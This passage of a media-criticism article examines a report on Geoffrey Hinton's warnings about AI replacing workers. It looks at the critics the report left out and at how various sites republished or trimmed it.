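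Landymore had better critics available. He writes that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all been outspoken about the technology's risks "to varying degrees", which is misleading about LeCun, who has been outspoken mainly in calling the fear of extinction ridiculous. The CBS article also quotes Nick Frosst, whom Hinton mentored and who co-founded the AI company Cohere. Frosst said that AI would change people's working days without replacing them, and that current technology doesn't "naturally" lead to AGI. He sells AI to businesses, so he has an interest in reassuring people, but he is a named critic who addressed both of the forecasts Landymore was reporting.

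Hinton's forecast is about what happens if AI becomes as smart as people, so the failures of 2025 don't refute it. They are relevant to a more immediate claim that Landymore leaves out. According to the McCourt School, Hinton gave call centre workers as a clear early example of people losing their jobs to cheaper and more capable AI.

Customer support is also one of the fields in which Landymore says agents had failed. He and Hinton therefore drew different conclusions from much the same kind of work, but the article's readers see only one side of that disagreement. Landymore says that replacing workers may not be easy, but he doesn't say that it will never happen.

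### Where the article went next

TRANSCEND Media Service, a peace-journalism site, republished Landymore's article in full on 8 December 2025. Its tags for the article included "billionaires", "monopoly capitalism" and "super rich" but none for extinction, so whoever chose them evidently read it as a story about wealth.

Others reposted only the beginning of the article. The Lifeboat Foundation's blog stopped after the quotation about AI doing any job, which left out the paragraph of doubts. On the day the article appeared, the blog post *Artificial Intelligence as “an issue that is going to impact every one…”* (2025) quoted the headline and first sentence of Landymore's article, followed by the McCourt School's much calmer account in full. Near the bottom of the post, Hinton agrees that nobody can confidently predict the next decade.

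*Fortune* reran Fore's story about the talk in August 2026 with a new headline, keeping the comparison with fog. No later report by Landymore on a warning of this kind has turned up, but he writes a lot, so there may be one.
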